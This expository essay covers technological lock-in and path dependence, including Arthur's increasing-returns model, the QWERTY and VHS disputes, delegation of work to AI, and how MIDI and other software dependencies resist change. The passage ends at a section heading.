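# Technological lock-in: how design choices in automated systems limit later options, and how far such systems can be reversed

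## What it means for a technical system to be locked in

Technological lock-in occurs when people stay with a technology, even if they would prefer an alternative, because switching would take too much money or effort, or because they cannot all switch together. Economists first developed the idea to explain how products and standards compete. Political scientists, organisation researchers and philosophers of technology have since applied it to institutions, firms and, more recently, AI.

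Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails of a track, is an example of lock-in. In the late 1820s the English engineer George Stephenson set the rails of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway 4 feet 8½ inches (143.5 cm) apart, a width he knew from coal tramways. The rest of Great Britain copied him, then much of Europe and North America, and today more than half of the world's railways use that gauge. Many engineers think a wider track would allow higher speeds, though it costs more to build. A railway that wants to exchange wagons with its neighbours can no longer choose one, because the wheels of every wagon on the network already fit the narrower track. Railways could still change other things, including their operators and their engines, which went from steam to diesel and electric on the same rails. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's much broader gauge failed in Britain, but Spain, Russia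 and India kept their own wide gauges, so the gauge was locked in only within each connected network.

### The basic terms

Path dependence means that what people can choose now depends on the order of earlier events and choices. If another width had spread first, engineers with the same knowledge might be building to it today. The looser version of the idea, "history matters", explains very little. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, object that history affects all human activity, so every decision would count as path dependent by that definition. They reserve the term for processes that reinforce themselves and narrow the options over time.

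Path dependence may end in lock-in. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report from the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik, treats lock-in as the stricter case, in which the alternatives are effectively out of reach, whereas path dependence can make one later choice harder than another. How hard a choice must be to count as out of reach is a matter of judgement. The relevant measure is the switching cost, which is everything a user must spend or give up to move from one system to another, including money, retraining, lost records, lost contacts and the months in which two systems have to run side by side.

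Switching costs are high largely because of dependencies. A dependency is anything that works only as long as another system behaves as it does now, as a railway wagon's wheels depend on the track gauge. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a Delft dissertation on the control of AI systems, Kuilman (2025) asks what it would take to remove all paper from the world. The printing press and libraries would have to go, along with word processors, which are electronic but grew out of writing on paper.

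Entrenchment is the process by which dependencies, rules and habits gather around a system and make it harder to change. Kuilman's example is the car. Roads, signs, driving instructors and examiners have built up around it, and the population finds cars normal, so anyone who wanted to do without cars would have to deal with all of these as well. A deeply entrenched system does not lock in its users if they are content with it and would remain so even if leaving were easy.

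### From open search to lock-in

Sydow and colleagues divide the process leading to lock-in into three phases. In the Preformation phase, the search is open. Habits and institutions already favour some options, but nobody can tell from people's choices where those choices will lead. The Formation phase begins when a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process, in which each repetition of a choice increases the benefit of the next. For example, the more drivers keep to one side of the road, the more a newcomer gains by doing the same. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of increasing returns to adoption, the property that a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. Reversal is still possible during the Formation phase but grows steadily harder. In the Lock-in phase, one pattern has displaced the rest, and even newcomers have to adopt it.

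The division into phases corrects Arthur's earlier account, which gave path-dependent processes four properties: nobody can predict the outcome, several outcomes are possible, the actors end up unable to shift, and the result may be inferior. Sydow and colleagues point out that these do not all hold at once, because the outcome is unpredictable only near the start and actors become unable to shift only near the end. People can therefore change the outcome most easily when they are least able to predict it, which philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma.

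Lock-in can begin with a deliberate move as well as with the accidental "small events" that economists often describe as triggers. In the contest between the videotape formats VHS and Betamax, Sydow and colleagues argue that the decisive move was an agreement the electronics firm Matsushita made with major Hollywood studios to secure films for VHS. Firms can try to bring about lock-in, but they cannot be sure of succeeding.

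How far lock-in removes alternatives depends on whether a technology or an organisation is locked in. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), a later reply to their critics, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch argue that a technology can reach a point where alternatives are out of reach or have disappeared, whereas an organisation usually keeps a limited range within which its members can vary what they do. Managers can also order people to stop, which no one in a market can do.

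The scheme is of limited use for prediction. Sydow and colleagues concede that a path is very hard to identify while it is starting, and they regard path dependence as the exception among organisational processes. Historians can divide a finished case into phases with some confidence, but the claim that a technology now spreading has entered the middle phase is a forecast.

### Lock-in and mere persistence

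Age and market share alone are weak evidence that a technology is locked in. Carpenters still use hammers because hammers work, and a carpenter who found a better tool could switch tomorrow. A better test is whether users would leave if switching cost nothing and everyone could switch at the same time. The second condition matters because someone who installs a second messaging app alone will find none of their friends there, even if the app is free.

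There are two competing explanations for why VHS beat Betamax in the videotape market, and only the first leaves room for lock-in. The first is that VHS won through feedback between shops and customers. Rental shops stocked the tapes that fitted most people's machines, and people bought the machines that played most of the tapes. Some VHS owners might then have switched to Betamax if they could all have moved together for free. The second is that VHS won because it suited buyers better, especially because it recorded for longer, and they would not have switched even on those terms. Sales figures alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Sydow and colleagues call Betamax the technologically superior standard, but they also insist that any charge of inefficiency needs a stated yardstick. A viewer who wants a whole film on one tape uses a different yardstick from an engineer.

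Other causes of persistence also look like lock-in. Managers sometimes keep funding a failing project to save face. Sydow and colleagues distinguish this from path dependence because such a project goes badly from the beginning, while a path-dependent one succeeds for a long time. They also treat sunk costs separately. A railway cannot recover what it paid for its old rails whether or not it changes gauge, so on the textbook view it should ignore that sum. The price of the new rails and wagons it would need is part of the switching cost.

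One weakness of the test is that it describes a single moment. Users who are happy with a system now may later want to leave it and be unable to. Sydow and colleagues use the term "rationality shift" for a change in circumstances that makes a rewarding pattern harmful, and they cite Polaroid and Kodak, which failed to master the change from film to digital photography. Before such a shift, a lock-in can exist without anyone noticing it. It therefore helps to ask what users would do under plausible future conditions as well as today.

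The test's other weakness is that it relies on preferences the technology may have shaped. Kuilman argues that a technology in wide use changes what people notice and value, until they may no longer be able to imagine doing without it. They would then say they did not want to leave, partly because of the system's influence on them. He supports this with philosophical argument and an analogy from ecology, where researchers suggest that people who lose contact with nature may also lose interest in protecting it. He does not measure the effect in users of technology. If he is right, the test misses some cases of lock-in. Taken too far, though, his argument would count every contented user as locked in, and the term would no longer be useful for telling cases apart.

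### Three grades of irreversibility

Writers on lock-in often call a step irreversible without making clear how strongly they mean it. At least three grades are worth keeping apart.

- **Physically impossible to undo.** An office that scans its paper files and then shreds them cannot recover what the scanner missed, whatever it is willing to pay.
- **Possible to undo, but very costly.** When the dollar rose in the 1980s, many American manufacturers could no longer compete at world prices, and factories closed. After the dollar fell again some of those factories could have covered their running costs, but reopening them would have been too expensive. Economists call this hysteresis, the property that going back takes a stronger push than going forward did.
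- **Affordable to undo, but unlikely to be chosen.** On most computers a typist can select another keyboard layout in the settings within a minute. The price is a spell of slow typing, and few people see a reason to pay it.

Each grade of lock-in needs a different kind of evidence. A claim that reversal is impossible must rest on physical facts. A claim that it is expensive needs an estimate, which depends on who pays, since an employer with one typist can retrain them for far less than a civil service would spend retraining all of its typists. A claim that people are unlikely to choose reversal requires knowledge of their incentives and habits, which can change quickly after an accident or a new law.

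Lock-in as defined above falls mostly in the costly grade. It falls in the unlikely grade when people would like to move but each waits for the others. If they do not want to move, the system persists but is not locked in. Sydow and colleagues describe the later phases as increasingly irreversible, but they cannot mean that reversal is physically impossible, since the same article discusses how organisations break out.

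### Leaving a provider and leaving e-mail

It also matters whether people are locked in to a type of system or to one instance of it. Computer scientists use "type" for a general category and "instances" for the particular things that fall under it. Kuilman applies the distinction to e-mail, where e-mail service is the type, and Gmail and ProtonMail are instances. E-mail services follow open standards, which are published technical rules that anyone may build to, so a person who closes a Gmail account can still write to everybody who has one. By contrast, Signal and WhatsApp did not exchange messages with each other when Kuilman wrote, so a user who left one for the other risked losing contacts. Switching e-mail providers can still be difficult because, as Kuilman notes, a provider can tie the mailbox to a calendar and other services that are harder to move.

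Suppose e-mail itself turned out to damage people's sense of connection with one another. Changing provider would not help, since every provider offers the same thing. Kuilman rightly remarks that there is no "undo button" that would make e-mail never have existed. But a society could in principle stop using e-mail, with enormous disruption, and this is a different grade of lock-in from being unable to erase the invention.

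Lock-in to a supplier and lock-in to a kind of technology are separate conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other or may even make it worse. For example, open standards make people less dependent on any single e-mail company. But they also let everyone reach everyone, which gives banks, employers and public offices a good reason to assume that each person has an address, and those assumptions make people depend on e-mail itself. Kuilman partly reaches this conclusion when he warns that an open standard can itself become dominant and oppressive.

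In AI, likewise, a firm that replaces one company's language model with another's has left a supplier but still relies on large models trained on huge amounts of data. Schön and colleagues describe several forces that keep the field tied to such models: expensive data centres and supply chains, and the industry standards, university courses and research priorities that have formed around them. Their account, based on a literature review and illustrated with six expert interviews, makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure what a change of direction would cost.

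### Two stronger claims

Two claims about technical systems go well beyond these definitions. The first is that people can hardly ever replace a whole system at once, because everything that depends on the old system would have to move at a single cutover, when the old system goes off and the new one takes over. This is a claim about cost and coordination. A few successful cutovers would be consistent with "hardly ever" and would show what conditions make a cutover possible.

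The other claim is that handing a task from human control to automation is irreversible. Its meaning depends on the grade and level intended. If it means that reversal is physically impossible, it is false for any machine that its owner can still switch off and whose work people can still do. It is harder to dismiss if it means that reversal would be costly because the trained staff have gone, or unlikely because nobody with the power to go back has a reason to. One hospital might give up a particular diagnostic program while medicine as a whole went on automating diagnosis, so reversing an instance need not reverse the type. The claim also assumes that people were in control before the handover. Philosophers say that people have meaningful human control when a system responds to relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to a person able to answer for them. An organisation may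 have lost that control before it automates anything further.

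## How early adoption decides which technology wins

When each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, a condition called increasing returns to adoption, a small early lead can decide which technology wins. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) describes an imaginary island where drivers at first use both sides of the road. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, and a small reward would no longer persuade anyone to drive on the other side.

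Returns can rise with adoption for several reasons. Makers and users learn from experience. Arthur says supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once real designs had flown. Large production runs can lower the cost of each unit. Compatibility also matters, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* notes of railway gauges. Other technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, which has a limited number of good hydroelectric sites. After a point, each further dam costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil.

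### Arthur's model

Arthur turned the idea into a mathematical model, which the *Economic Journal* published in 1989. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the first version as a working paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites because the argument went so strongly against the economics of the time. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the article has over 13,000 citations.

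In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it permanently. Half the adopters, called R, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. An outside observer knows everything about the market except when each adopter's equipment will wear out, so to the observer the adopters arrive in random order, with an R or an S equally likely to be next. Arthur calls the unknown events that determine this order "historical small events".

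The payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r n_A | b_R + r n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s n_A | b_S + s n_B |

n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The term a_R is what A would be worth to an R adopter if nobody else had it, and r is the amount each earlier adopter adds to that value. The other terms work in the same way. R adopters prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, and S adopters prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S. Returns are increasing when r and s are positive.

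An S adopter gives up B for A when A pays more, that is, when

a_S + s n_A > b_S + s n_B.

Moving the adoption terms to one side and dividing by s gives the lead that A needs in order to win over S adopters:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

The same steps for an R adopter give the lead that B needs:

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r.

Each threshold is the strength of a preference divided by the value of one extra adopter, so it rises when preferences are stronger and falls when each extra adopter adds more value.

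While the lead stays between the two thresholds, R adopters choose A and S adopters choose B, so the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with each arrival. Once the lead crosses a threshold, both types choose the leading technology, so its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix on the mathematics, describes such a threshold as an absorbing barrier, or point of no return. A random walk between two absorbing barriers reaches one of them with probability one, so a single technology eventually wins every new adopter.

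Suppose that R adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, S adopters value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. Both thresholds are then a lead of 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters. If 60 people have chosen A and 40 have chosen B, the next S adopter would get the same value from either: 8 + 6 = 14 from A and 10 + 4 = 14 from B. Once one more person adopts A, everyone who follows chooses A, including the S adopters, who would have chosen B if nobody had adopted either technology yet.

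In this example, each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If undecided adopters choose at random, the contest lasts a little over 400 adoptions on average. A contest that ended after 415 adoptions would stand at 218 to 197, or about 52.5 percent to 47.5 percent. The trailing technology would never gain another adopter, even though those market shares look like healthy competition.

Preferences still affect the odds. If R adopters valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 40 to attract them, while A would still need a lead of only a little over 20 to attract S adopters. A would then win about two times in three. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can calculate these odds but cannot predict which technology will win.

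With diminishing returns, a technology that gets far ahead becomes less attractive, and even people who prefer it choose its rival, which shrinks its lead. With constant returns, people always choose the technology they prefer. Arthur shows that the market ends up split evenly in both cases, whatever order people arrive in. The order has a lasting effect on market shares only when returns are increasing.

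Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out. If the benefit in the example stopped growing after 15 adopters, it could never exceed 1.5, too little to overcome a preference worth 2, and S adopters would always choose B. Strong differences between users can also keep two technologies in use. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine, the ring and the mule, side by side until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers differed in the raw cotton they could get.

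The threshold is sharp partly because there are only two types of adopter. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (2008) replaces them with people whose preferences follow a bell curve. Arthur had expected that such variety would turn the sharp threshold into a gradual change, with more people abandoning their first preference as the lead grows. A real market may therefore have no single adoption that marks the moment of lock-in.

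### How the worse technology can win

In the worked example, neither technology is better overall. Arthur used a separate table to show how a technology that is worse in the long run can win. Two of his main critics, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, built their reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* around this table. In it, all adopters are alike. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 0.3 with each adoption.

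| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. B never gets its first adopter, so it never improves. After 100 adoptions, a newcomer receives 20 from A, but would have received 34 from B if the previous 100 people had chosen B. Each person chose sensibly, taking the better of the two payoffs on offer. Chance plays no part, so anyone who knew the table could predict the result.

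Arthur describes path-dependent processes as unpredictable and possibly inferior in their outcomes. In the two examples, the unpredictability comes from the order of arrival, and the possible inferiority comes from payoffs that rise at different rates. Mathematicians call a process non-ergodic when early accidents can decide where it ends up, and ergodic when they average out.

The outcome is also inflexible, meaning that small taxes or subsidies stop working. In the worked example, when A leads by 21 adopters, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade the next S adopter to take B. At a lead of 120 the subsidy would have to exceed 10, and at a lead of 1,020 it would have to exceed 100. A large enough subsidy would still work, so reversal in the model grows more expensive over time but never becomes physically impossible. Arthur warns that a subsidy big enough to revive the losing technology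 may drive out the winning one, which makes it hard for a government to keep both in use.

The model also gives historians a reason to be cautious about assuming that petrol cars beat steam cars in North America because petrol was superior. Engineers improve the technology that people buy, so superiority can be a result of adoption as well as a cause. In Arthur's account, petrol gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to it. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car engine and cost no more in fuel, though he advises caution about such engineering claims. No steam car has received the decades of investment that petrol cars have, so the two cannot be compared fairly.

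### What the model leaves out

Arthur states several assumptions that keep his model simple. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early users. Adopters cannot wait, and their payoffs depend on how many people chose before them but not on how many choose later, so they don't need to forecast. In real markets people do forecast, wait and offer discounts, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that these responses make harmful lock-in much rarer than one would expect from the table.

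They begin with foresight. When everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, as it often does with a shared standard, people who know the table and expect well over 30 adopters can all see that B will be better. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that they will choose it. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice alone, but so is everyone choosing A. Somebody who expects 100 other people to choose A will get about 20 by joining them and about 4 by choosing B alone. So besides knowing the payoffs, people need some reason to expect that the others will choose B. Arthur similarly argues that expectations about which competing standard will prevail, "even if founded on very little", can become self-fulfilling.

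Their argument about ownership is stronger. If early adopters never share in the later gains, everybody would rather go last, and it is unclear why anyone goes first. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to firms choosing between two towns that each become more profitable as more firms arrive. The main landowner in the town with better prospects can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. A company with a patent on a technology can similarly charge early adopters less and make up the difference later.

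Arthur's table can be used to estimate what it might cost to get people to adopt B. Before anyone has adopted either technology, B's owner could pay the first adopter 6 to cover the gap between B's payoff of 4 and A's payoff of 10, the next adopter 5.7, and so on. By the twentieth adopter the payments would total about 63, and B would then attract new users without help. An owner who waited until 100 people had chosen A would need to pay about 435 to reach that point, even if nobody else chose A while the payments were being made. In both cases the owner could recover the money by charging later adopters part of what they gain.

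This works only if someone owns B, knows how good it will become and can afford to wait for the return. The owner of A may offer discounts too. Nobody owns the left side of the road, and nobody has an exclusive right to charge later users of an open standard. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that free riders, who benefit without paying, can cause difficulties, but they argue that more wealth is available to attract people to the better site. Their criticism narrows the range of markets to which the table applies, without refuting Arthur's mathematics. The model fits best where nobody owns the competing technologies and users cannot coordinate.

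The videotape market shows how much sponsors can matter. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The electronics company RCA introduced VHS in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour machine at $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Betamax's early lead did not decide the contest. Both sides also recruited other manufacturers to their format, which Arthur's model rules out. IIASA's account of his work nevertheless presents VHS as the winner over a technically better rival. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the two machines were technically very similar, and that the larger VHS cassette always allowed a better combination of picture quality and playing time.

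### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The standard typewriter keyboard, named QWERTY after its first six letters, became the best-known example of lock-in to an inferior technology. Early typewriters had various layouts, most commonly alphabetical. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found that alphabetical order made the keys of his machine jam. After many experiments, he chose an arrangement in which the typing bars came up from different directions for most words. The Remington factory in New York produced about 1,000 of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, until other manufacturers had to adopt it too.

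August Dvorak invented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard in 1932, and Arthur repeats a report that it was 35 percent faster. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of a market settling on an inferior technology. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise him, typists did not learn Dvorak because the machines were hard to find, which was in turn because nobody had learned to use them. David also accepted a claim that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days of the start of training. He concluded that competition had pushed the industry into the wrong standard too early, and that separate decisions by many people had kept it there.

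The ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with David's explanation. If the figure is right, a large employer with its own typists and typewriters could have recovered the cost almost at once, without waiting for any other firm to move. Yet few employers switched. The simplest explanation is that the gain was much smaller than the figure implies.

In a 1990 article, *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the evidence and traced the most dramatic claims to Dvorak himself. An account reposted on Yarchive, an archive of internet discussions, describes a study for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. The researchers carefully chose QWERTY typists who could be compared fairly with the Dvorak typists, and the QWERTY typists always performed better. The study ended serious attempts to change over, and later research on keyboard design also found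 little advantage in Dvorak. These results remove most of the reason for calling QWERTY a costly mistake, though they do not prove that it is the best possible layout. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, declares that the evidence "has been cooked" and objects to the keyboard story because people use it in arguments against free markets.

To separate the claims that people make with such stories, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

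- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Had VHS and Betamax been equally good, an accidental victory for either would fit here.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, though they chose sensibly with the information they had.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have found out, that a better path was available and feasible, and still did not take it.

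Only the third degree, they argue, contradicts the standard economic view that markets make good use of what people know. Much of what makes lock-in stories persuasive comes from examples of the weaker degrees. The case Arthur considers most common in practice is close to the second degree. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. He mentions the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system as examples.

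The definition of the third degree depends heavily on the word "feasible". Liebowitz and Margolis hold that if arranging a joint move would cost more than the move is worth, there is no feasible alternative and staying is efficient. Suppose a thousand offices would all prefer a different file format, but organising the change would cost more than they would gain. By this definition the market has not failed, yet the offices are still locked in to a format they would all rather leave. Whether users are locked in is therefore a separate question from whether the market has failed.

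David made a similar distinction in his later replies, arguing that a process is path dependent if it is non-ergodic, whether or not its outcome is inefficient. A finding that Dvorak typists are no faster would therefore leave open whether early events decided which keyboard people use. This is a sound defence of the concept, but it gives up much of what made the 1985 article striking, which was the claim that the world was using the wrong keyboard and could cheaply have changed it.

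Early adoption can decide which of several workable standards wins, and training and equipment can then protect the winner against a rival that is only slightly better. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that QWERTY is a known and easily avoidable mistake. The role of chance is also open to dispute. Arthur lists among his writings a comment on the thesis that QWERTY would win every time if history were repeated. He also notes that Belgium, Portugal and Turkey adopted their own standard layouts. This suggests that more than one result was possible, although differences between languages may explain some of the variation.

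### Delegating work to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's reasoning to people who hand work to AI systems. Their approaches range from adopting a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves to accepting any output without an obvious error. Hila argues that careful users may drift towards accepting output by default, because they fall behind once most others are producing work faster.

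The central equation gives the value to one person of following a path A, here heavy delegation to AI:

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r n_A.

U_A is the value to the individual, and n_A is the number of people who already delegate in this way. P_A is the quality of the results and C_A is the effort the process takes, so P_A divided by C_A is the quality obtained per unit of effort. In the last term, which comes from Arthur, r is the benefit that each additional user brings to the others, for instance through shared tools and ways of working.

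In Arthur's equation, the basic worth of a technology is fixed and each adoption adds to it. Hila makes the quality of the results depend on adoption as well. Quality may rise at first, but beyond a threshold, n_A†, it falls as more people delegate. Hila attributes this fall to unnoticed errors spreading from one piece of work to another and to people becoming less able to judge the output.

Whether delegation then becomes less attractive depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that C_A is 1, that each new user adds 0.1 through the last term, and that past the threshold each also lowers quality by 0.05. Each new user past the threshold then raises the value of delegating by 0.05 for everyone else, even though the work gets worse. If each lowered quality by 0.2 instead, that value would fall by 0.1 per user. Because the formula divides by effort, it gives a very high value to a task that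 takes almost no effort, even if the result is poor. It may therefore describe the temptation to delegate better than it describes what the work is worth.

All of this comes from a model. Hila does not estimate r or C_A, does not say how many users it would take to reach the threshold, and has no data showing that quality has fallen anywhere. If AI systems improve faster than errors spread, or if people learn to check them with less effort, the decline may never happen.

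Hila describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating no matter what the others do, yet everyone would be better off if they all checked their work. The equation alone does not show this. Its last term adds a benefit for doing what others do, so if checking carried a similar benefit and nearly everyone checked, a lone delegator would lose that benefit. That person would still gain by delegating only if the effort saved were worth more, which also depends on numbers Hila does not supply.

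The difference affects how people can leave such a state. In Arthur's table, 100 people who moved from A to B together would not want to go back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person who had agreed to check carefully would still gain by quietly returning to delegation, so a coordinated move would not last without enforcement. Hila proposes that groups discuss and agree on how their members may use AI, and that institutions require disclosure, audit the work and penalise those who break the rules. A lasting minority of careful users might also prevent complete lock-in. Even without such measures, Hila expects the state could become unstable once errors multiplied and nobody could tell careful work from careless work.

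## How a design choice becomes hard to change once other things depend on it

Lock-in can come from people adopting the same technology, but also from the programs, devices and files that accumulate around a system. These additions can make the system's design hard to change even when it has one owner and no rival.

An engineer usually makes a design choice to solve an immediate problem. Other parts of the system then come to rely on it through interfaces (the agreed points where one part passes information to another) and data formats (the rules for laying out stored information). Some rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. By the time anyone wants to change the choice, the engineer may be unable to list everything the change would break.

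### Counting the dependents

Suppose a school gives each pupil a four-digit number because its plastic cards have room for only four digits. Three programs read the number directly from the school's register, and other programs use the output of those three.

| Reads the register directly | Uses the output of that program | Uses the output at one further remove |
|---|---|---|
| Library catalogue | Overdue letters, stock report | |
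| Canteen till | Parents' bills, kitchen orders | School accounts |
| Exam timetable | Seating plan | |

Three programs use the register directly, and six more depend on it indirectly. A school that wants five-digit numbers therefore has to check all nine. If each program had three dependents of its own and shared none of them, three levels of dependents would contain 39 programs (3 + 9 + 27).

Some dependent programs can be left alone. The canteen could make its till convert each new number into a spare four-digit one before passing it on. The bills, kitchen orders and accounts could then stay as they are, leaving six programs to check. But the school would have to maintain the conversion for as long as the old programs ran.

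The table also leaves out a secretary's spreadsheet that sorts pupils by number to find out who has been at the school longest. The spreadsheet works because the school has always issued numbers in order of enrolment, though it never promised to. If the school starts issuing numbers at random, all nine programs will keep working, but the spreadsheet will give wrong answers without any error message. The people who run the register cannot warn the secretary, because they do not know the spreadsheet exists.

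A small risk to each dependent system becomes a large overall risk when there are many of them. Suppose a change has a 2 percent chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. With nine dependent systems, the chance that nothing breaks is 0.98⁹, or about 83 percent. With 100, it is about 13 percent. A company whose software runs on millions of computers should expect to break something almost every time it makes such a change.

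### The MIDI standard

MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, lets synthesizers and computers control one another. In the early 1980s each synthesizer maker had its own digital interface, and converting between them took too much hardware and software to be worthwhile. Dave Smith, whose company Sequential Circuits made synthesizers, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave Smith* (2013) that he proposed a common interface in a five-page paper in 1981. Most American manufacturers were not interested, and some thought it too slow. Smith went ahead with four Japanese companies, Roland, Yamaha, Korg and Kawai, and aimed for a cheap, simple interface that everyone could accept. Sequential Circuits shipped the first MIDI instrument at the end of 1982.

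Microsoft's *Making music with MIDI just got a real boost in Windows 11* (2026) describes the original MIDI design, in which messages are one to three bytes long and travel at 31,250 bits per second. Each byte takes up ten bits on the cable, so a three-byte message takes about one millisecond and a five-note chord about five. Seven bits record how hard a player strikes a key, which limits the value to a scale from 0 to 127. This was good enough for connecting two keyboards with the cheap parts of the day. MIDI later spread to computers and mobile phones, and Smith remarks that its makers never quite imagined the billions of installations that followed.

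In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it had rewritten decades of MIDI code in Windows. It had tried not to break anything it knew depended on the old code. For example, the new code keeps the old names of MIDI connections by default, because music programs and song files store those names and use them to find instruments. Microsoft had also tested the code with customers and equipment makers for several years.

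The release still broke some devices and programs, according to Microsoft's *Windows MIDI Services 2026 release* (2026). Drivers from one group of companies froze the whole MIDI service. Some programs received no notes because the new code stamped incoming messages with future times. Several old Hercules DJ controllers stopped working because they used DirectMusic, an interface that Microsoft had told developers to abandon 20 years earlier. DirectMusic had kept working only because the code around it had barely changed. One user commented that his music software now recognised his controller only if he switched the controller on first. Microsoft planned to let users go back to the old code from the end of June 2026, but would not promise to keep that option available.

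### Lanier's argument about exact ideas

In *The Gory Antigora*, a 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software is harder to change than other human artifacts once people have built on it. He started from the brittleness of software. A small change to a program often crashes it, whereas a small change to an animal's DNA usually makes little or no difference to the animal. Engineers therefore cannot adapt a program through many small, safe steps, as evolution adapts a species. Software also forces people to state exactly ideas that had worked partly because they were vague. Once other programs rely on the exact version, it is much harder to withdraw.

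Lanier later used MIDI to illustrate this in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. According to *Jaron Lanier*, a Los Angeles Times review of the book, he describes MIDI as a casual, expedient way to represent notes on a keyboard synthesizer, and says it became the standard for music in software because it was available and easy to build on. A keyboard player presses a key and releases it, but a violinist can keep altering a note for as long as it lasts. To fully express such changes on several notes at once, MIDI must use most or all of its channels, the separate lines on which it sends instructions.

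Smith's account suggests that the design was less casual than Lanier implies. Smith presented it in public, heard the complaint that it was too slow, and accepted limits so that rival firms would join. The design was a sensible choice for the early 1980s, but it remained in use after the conditions that justified it had changed.

MIDI's definition of a note did eventually change. In 2020 the MIDI Association, the industry's standards body, published MIDI 2.0, which lets a player shape each note separately and removes the limit of 128 values. Microsoft expects MIDI 1.0 to stay, and Windows now translates between the two standards, so an older program can still use a new instrument, though it receives the coarser values. In *Kicking Off the Conversation* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to his critics, Lanier wrote that the cost of reversing a mistake in digital infrastructure "rises over time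 to infinity". The MIDI case supports only a weaker claim: replacing the old standard outright became so expensive that the industry added a second one beside it, 37 years after the first appeared.

Translation is also a remedy that older technologies often lack. In a passage that appears in New Music USA's *Same As It Ever Was*, Lanier compares software with the London Underground, where narrow tunnels built more than a century ago leave no room for air conditioning on several lines. He considers software worse because every program must match the details of the others perfectly. But once someone has written a translator, anyone can copy it to another computer for almost nothing, whereas engineers would have to widen each tunnel separately.

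Lanier's other main example is the computer file. Until the mid-1980s, some influential designers opposed files. Ted Nelson, who invented linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, wanted a single field of data with no boundaries between documents. UNIX, Windows and the finished Macintosh all used files, and students now learn about them as if they were a fact of nature. Lanier admits that nobody can tell whether losing the alternative matters.

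The programmer Eric Raymond disagreed in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. He argued that people have to move information from one place to another, and that to do so they must pack it into a named block of data, which is a file. If he is right, files persist because they are useful, and users would keep them even if switching were easy. His argument is persuasive for sending data between machines, but it does not show that people must also organise their own work in files. Many phone apps show photographs or notes without showing any files, although the phone still stores the data in files, which other programs depend on.

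Raymond also called lock-in a myth, citing the work of Liebowitz and Margolis. He argued that a monopolist with no new customers to win must keep raising its prices until leaving costs its customers less than staying. Lanier answered that Microsoft's code would outlive the company. The two were partly talking about different things. Raymond's argument explains how customers escape a supplier, and it applies only where an owner can raise the price. MIDI is an open standard, so rising prices will never drive its users away, and the equipment that depends on it will remain even if every company that designed the standard closes.

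### When software fixes the meaning of a law

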